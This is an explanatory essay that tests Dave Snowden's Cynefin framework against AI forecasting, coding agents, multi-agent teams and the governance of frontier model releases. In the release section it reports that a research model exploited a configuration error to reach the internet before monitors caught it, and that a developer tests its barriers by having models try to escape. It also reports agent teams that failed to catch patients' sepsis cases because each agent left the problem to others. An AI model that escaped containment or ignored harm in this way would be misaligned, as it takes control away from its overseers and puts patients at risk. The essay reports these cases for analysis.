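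Snowden's best support comes from situations where a trend breaks. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the start of a series of numbers and asked for a range of likely future values. They then measured whether more capable models did better, on a scale from 1 (always better) to −1 (always worse). More capable models tended to do worse (−0.62) on artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut them, but better (+0.61) when growth was linear before a similar drop. The pattern also appeared in real records of 1,339 measles seasons in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962, where more capable models tended to forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

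Better models recognised the growth more readily and extended it too far. Telling them what the numbers represented solved the problem for COVID-19 but did not help with hyperinflation, although the models could usually identify the crisis when asked. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly suggested that a currency reform might end Brazil's 1980s hyperinflation. It then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

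Merrill and colleagues found no such failure when they scored the same forecasts as answers to yes-or-no questions. Most of the questions that Metaculus gave to both people and bots in the spring were yes-or-no questions, so its tournament could miss the problem. But the study did not test people, and many people also expected American house prices to keep rising in 2006. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning effort to a minimum for the real-world series and the artificial epidemics.

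All these tests leave out part of what Snowden cares about, because someone else has already chosen the question and the forecaster doesn't act on the answer. In a hospital where staff conceal near misses, managers have to notice that reports are missing, ask why, and try something that will itself change how staff behave. None of the forecasting studies shows whether AI can do this better than people.

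### The gorilla in the scan

Snowden often cites a 2013 study by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe that is some evidence against his premise about people. They asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last case. Twenty of the 24 did not see it, though eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

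In the podcast, Snowden defends the radiologists who missed the gorilla. He says people evolved to save energy by ignoring most of what is in front of them, and scans almost never contain a gorilla. This explains the failure, but the failure still matters because, by his own account, surprise triggers abduction, and someone who doesn't notice the gorilla never starts to wonder how it got there. He also admits that a talent for making unexpected connections makes people prone to conspiracy theories.

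His solution is to use many observers. He told Amplifying Cognition that an organisation should put an issue to its whole workforce, have everyone interpret it within a few minutes, and look for the minority who see something different. "You'll find that 17% have seen a gorilla", he said, and managers can then talk to them. If one of those people just walked in and reported a gorilla, they would be ignored. The 17% comes from four radiologists in one experiment, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how many people in a workforce will spot what the others miss. The method still makes sense because it picks out minority observations. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which would have lost the gorilla because most of the radiologists didn't see it.

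Snowden says in the podcast that people are "really bad as individual decision-makers" but very good in extended families and clans. So the claim that people are good at abduction becomes a claim about well-organised groups that use software to find the unusual answers. It gives no reason to prefer a single manager's hunch to a machine's suggestion. It might even give a reason to include AI systems among the observers, provided that they don't all share the same blind spots, so many copies of one model would add little.

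Snowden is also wrong to claim that people abduce without training data. In a 2010 post for Cognitive Edge, he reported with approval Max Boisot's view that abduction rests on "coherence with prior experience". The London taxi drivers he admires spend years acquiring that experience. People may well need far fewer examples than machines do, and they learn by acting in the world as well as by reading about it, but these differences don't show that only people can form a new hypothesis.

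### Who should answer for the decision?

Snowden's argument about abduction is too weak to show that people must lead. AI can produce new hypotheses, at least in mathematics, and it forecasts many world events about as well as professionals. How well people reason depends heavily on how they work together. Snowden could still be right that people must lead, because who should be accountable is a separate question from who reasons best.

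If an AI's proposals for getting hospital staff to report near misses worked better than the managers' own over several years, the hospital would have good reason to use them. But if an experiment the AI proposed led to a patient's death, the family would still want someone to explain the choice, and a regulator or court would need someone to hold responsible, however well the AI had scored at forecasting. A society may also reserve some moral choices for people, such as whom to put at risk for the benefit of others.

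However, a person can be accountable without doing all the thinking. A hospital's directors already answer for dosing software whose calculations few of them could check. They do need enough understanding to question the system and enough authority to stop it, and this oversight will be harder if relying on AI weakens judgement, as Snowden fears. A manager who only approved whatever the AI recommended would give the hospital someone to blame but little control.

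In the podcast, Snowden says he worries most about the lack of political control over AI, and he complains that a few very rich people with similar backgrounds are deciding the world's future. If AI can reason abductively after all, these people will have a more powerful tool, and his concern becomes more urgent.

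## How have others used Cynefin to adopt and govern AI, and does it help?

Snowden asks which situations suit a machine. Most people who apply Cynefin to AI ask instead what kind of situation an organisation enters when it starts to use AI. These questions can have different answers. For example, a company may give an AI system only routine work, which is "clear" in Cynefin's terms, and still not know how its staff will behave once they depend on it.

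### Coding agents

The software architect Chris Richardson argues in *Why GenAI-based coding agents are a complex domain in Cynefin* (March 2026) that working with coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on request, is complex. He puts ordinary developer tools, such as programming languages and databases, in the clear or complicated domain because they follow stable rules that a developer can learn. With a coding agent, a prompt that works with one version of a model may fail with the next, and a small change of wording can produce a very different program.

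He concludes that companies that treat an agent as a more advanced kind of automation will trust it too much and spend too little on checking it, so automated tests and live monitoring should replace written policy as the main form of control. He also thinks the central team that supplies developers with tools should change from a "policy factory" that prescribes one way of working to a "learning amplifier" that lets teams run safe-to-fail experiments and spreads whatever works.

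Richardson's advice is sensible, but one of his reasons is weak. He stresses that a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different code. But randomness alone doesn't make a situation complex. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it can predict quite accurately what the wheel will earn over a year. A company could likewise estimate an agent's failure rate by giving it a thousand tasks and counting the failures. Richardson's better reason is that the result depends on the prompt, the model, the tools and the existing code, and these keep changing, so last year's failure rate may no longer hold.

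*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that a team can move a problem from the complex domain to the complicated one by writing an executable specification, which states what a program must do in a form that a computer can test. Once the requirements are that precise, experts can analyse the work. The paper locates the complexity in what users need and how their needs will change, rather than in the software itself, since a program gives the same output whenever its input and state are the same. If so, writing the specification becomes the hard part, because an agent can pass every test and still build a product that nobody wants.

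### Leaders and governments

Manning, Jaeger-Helton and Ellis (2026) combine Snowden's question with the newer one in *The Human Element of AI-Engineering Leadership*. They worry that engineers who become leaders will treat an organisation as a closed system, where they can control the surroundings and repeat a test until they understand the system. But an organisation exists only because people keep repeating certain behaviour, and people change their minds, so nobody can reset it to run the same test again.

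Manning and his co-authors think AI could greatly improve efficiency in the simple (now clear) domain and can solve the puzzles of the complicated one. They put organisations and societies in the complex domain. The Cynefin Company's newsletter, by contrast, leaves every complicated decision to experts.

Manning and colleagues also think AI changes the organisation that adopts it. A system trained on past records carries the assumptions of the time when it was built. If a company uses it to assess staff and allocate money, the company will reward what worked before, and staff will adapt to that. When conditions outside change, the company may fall from the clear domain into the chaotic one. For example, a retailer whose software orders stock based on ten years of sales records might keep ordering goods that customers no longer want, having dismissed the buyers who would have noticed. Manning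 and colleagues give no real case of this.

Their remedy is "collective reflexivity", which means continually questioning the assumptions behind both human and machine decisions. They say leaders should ask what must stay true for an AI's output to remain valid, and which signals the AI might miss. When a new kind of problem appears, leaders should "swarm" it by gathering an unusual mix of people around it instead of handing it to a standing department. The paper argues for these practices but doesn't test whether leaders who follow them get better results.

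In GovInsider's *Act, sense, respond*, James Lewis, a director at the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the chaotic domain's sequence to public agencies. In his example, an agency gives its call-centre staff an AI tool for finding information, measures accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and then expands, adjusts or drops the tool. This doesn't fit the chaotic domain, because it is a safe-to-fail probe and the call centre has no emergency to bring under control. Richardson and Lewis therefore recommend nearly the same thing under different domain labels, and their shared advice to start small and measure doesn't depend on either label.

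Cynefin is rarely used in AI regulation. Policy writers more often take the distinction between complicated and complex directly from complexity science. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), for example, cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for the distinction and warns that treating AI in society as merely complicated "invites a false sense of governability".

### When agents work in teams

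The central claim of complexity science is that nobody can infer how a whole will behave by studying its parts separately. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested something close to this on AI systems, though without using Cynefin. They gave the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of nine (a project manager and eight coders), all running on the same model. They ran this comparison with five models from the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four authors work.

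In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers made it impossible to meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the lowest possible average for meeting the first goal was $1,445. The agents had to choose how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

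With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team of agents than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent therefore gives little idea of how a team will behave, and the gap on one job is a poor predictor of the gap on another.

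Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Coders each assigned one piece of the program were less likely than a single agent to run the whole program and notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to repair it. The explanation fit the news recommender less well, holding consistently for only one model.

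Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis job, but only with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level and nearly closed the gap on the news recommender for every model but one. A similar pairing worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals.

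In Cynefin's terms, the team's behaviour was complex at first, because analysing one agent would not have revealed it. The researchers then ran each arrangement about thirty times and found a likely cause and a remedy, which moves the sepsis problem at least part of the way into the complicated domain. Teams of AI agents may be easier to understand than the organisations that use them, because nobody can rerun a hospital or a government thirty times from the same starting point. However, the result covers only Anthropic's models, on jobs in which the agents had to give up some safety or some savings.

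### An illustration: releasing a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and releasing one involves four of Cynefin's domains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, arranges the company's precautions by stage: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The table sorts the precautions by Cynefin domain as an illustration, which OpenAI itself does not do.

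| Domain | Part of the release | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fixed checks | Trains models without live internet access and automatically pauses the work if one gets online |
| Complicated | Expert evaluation | Tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions; outside parties test it too |
| Complex | Effects on society | Examines alerts from employees' use before the public release |
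| Chaotic | An incident under way | Can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt |

Sorting the measures this way shows that they could miss a model's social effects. Employees of an AI company are a poor sample of the public, and their use of a model can't show how schools, employers or fraudsters will adapt to it. A model could pass every review and still have effects that no expert foresaw.

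An incident in September shows how quickly the domain can change. Monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A wrong setting is a fault in the clear domain, but it led to an emergency in which the first task was to stop, and then to a complicated search for the security gap. The halt order is partly clear, like the hospital's standby generator.

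Expert evaluation may not belong wholly in the complicated domain either. In its September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants to build safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each new model behaves in new ways, experts can't fully rely on what they learned from the last one.

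### When failure cannot be afforded

A safe-to-fail probe works only if the decision-maker can tolerate the failure. A call centre can switch off a bad search tool, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall them once other people have copied them. Anyone who ranks AI with nuclear war, as Snowden did in 2019, should not treat every release as an experiment.

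Running several probes in parallel, as Snowden insists, makes this worse. Suppose each probe has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* probes does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten probes and 39% for fifty. The total risk could therefore be unacceptable even if each team correctly judged its own risk to be small.

Snowden could reply that an experiment with a small chance of catastrophe is not safe-to-fail, so Cynefin already rules it out. That is correct by his definition, but it leaves no next step for a decision-maker who faces a complex situation and has no permissible probe. The decision-maker could shrink the experiment until its failure would be tolerable, for example by testing a model in a sealed computing environment. OpenAI checks its barriers by having teams of its models try to escape. Such a test is safe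 only if another barrier holds when the first fails, and the September incident began with a barrier that someone had set up wrongly.

Small experiments also miss harms that appear only at scale or after years. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that by the time people properly understand an AI system's effects, it may be too late to intervene. The paper recommends that policymakers be able to act early and on a large scale, that rules respond quickly to changing conditions, and that authorities set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. Unlike a probe, a threshold sets in advance when to stop. Developers can also wait, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Users lose something when a release is delayed, but a delay can be reversed, unlike a catastrophe.

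### Who chooses the domain?

People often disagree about which domain they are in, and may pick the one that suits them. An AI company could call its product complicated to argue that its own experts should judge it, or complex to argue that detailed rules are premature.

*Amidst Uncertainty* (Kemell, Ventilä and colleagues, 2019) gives some idea of how much people disagree when sorting decisions into Cynefin's domains. It followed one Finnish software start-up, founded by one of the researchers to make a wristband that would replace business cards. For six months in 2018, the founder recorded 136 decisions in a video diary. The founder and a second researcher then sorted them independently and agreed on 89, or 65%. Two people assigning labels at random in the study's final proportions would agree about 35% of the time, so agreement was well above chance, but many decisions didn't fit clearly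 into one domain. The second researcher settled 25 of the 47 disagreements after reading the founder's reasons and discussed the other 22 with a third researcher.

Kurtz and Snowden would welcome the disputes because they think people learn from comparing their reasons. This may be true of colleagues with a common aim, but comparing reasons helps less when a regulator and a company disagree, because the company gains from one of the answers. They need someone with the authority to decide, and Cynefin doesn't provide one.

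In their final count, Kemell and colleagues classed 63 of the start-up's decisions as simple, 46 as complicated, 21 as complex and none as chaotic. They conclude that 85% of a start-up's decisions need no experiment, although earlier researchers had placed software start-ups between the complex and chaotic domains. The 85% seems to include six decisions that Kemell and colleagues put in none of the four domains. The simple and complicated decisions alone make up 80%.

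The finding is a useful warning against labelling everything new as complex, and probably applies to much of the work of adopting AI. But it comes from one company, and the count treats all decisions equally, so ordering a display banner counts as much as the complex decision of how long to carry on without funding. Kemell and colleagues also sorted the decisions afterwards, when, as Kurtz and Snowden warned, a path that nobody could have foreseen looks logical. They note that Cynefin is meant to help people act, whereas they used it to classify past decisions.

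### Leaders who refuse to look

Bob Emiliani, a critic of conventional management, raises a different objection in *Thoughts On the Cynefin Framework* (2023). He argues that Cynefin assumes leaders want to solve the problem, but their position lets them deny that there is one. He adds a "Closed" domain, in which a leader senses something distasteful, categorises the threat and diverts people to other work. His examples include bosses who ignore workers' warnings about quality. He would also create separate frameworks for leaders and workers, because workers can't deny problems as leaders can. He still considers the original useful.

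Snowden dismissed this on LinkedIn as "a weird form of conspiracy theory". A better defence is that Cynefin describes problems, and a leader can refuse to look at a problem in any domain. Snowden and Boone also recommended an anonymous channel for dissent, so they did not assume that leaders always listen. But a channel achieves little if the person who receives the dissent can ignore it. At OpenAI, employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and EconoTimes reports that disagreements go to the company's Safety Advisory Group. This means a warning can be reviewed a second time inside the company, but Emiliani would want to know who can overrule the company itself.

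### Does it improve decisions?

There is little evidence that Cynefin improves decisions. Richardson, Lewis, and Manning and colleagues all recommend it for AI without comparing organisations that used it with those that did not. In medicine, *Creating a healthcare variant CYNEFIN framework to improve leadership and urgent decision-making* merges the complex and chaotic domains and advises leaders to act, probe, sense and respond. It asserts that this supports safe, high-quality care, but acknowledges that more research is needed. The merger removes a boundary that Snowden considers fundamental, and without a test it is unclear which version works better in hospitals.

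Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign managers to learn either Cynefin or a plain checklist, then put both groups through the same simulated AI incident. Judges who don't know which training each manager received would score their decisions. The checklist group is needed because any training might help by making people stop and think. Cynefin's defenders can fairly say that few management frameworks have passed a trial like this, and that a shared vocabulary takes little effort to adopt. Those are reasonable grounds for using Cynefin to start a discussion, but a poor basis for deciding that a powerful model is safe to release.
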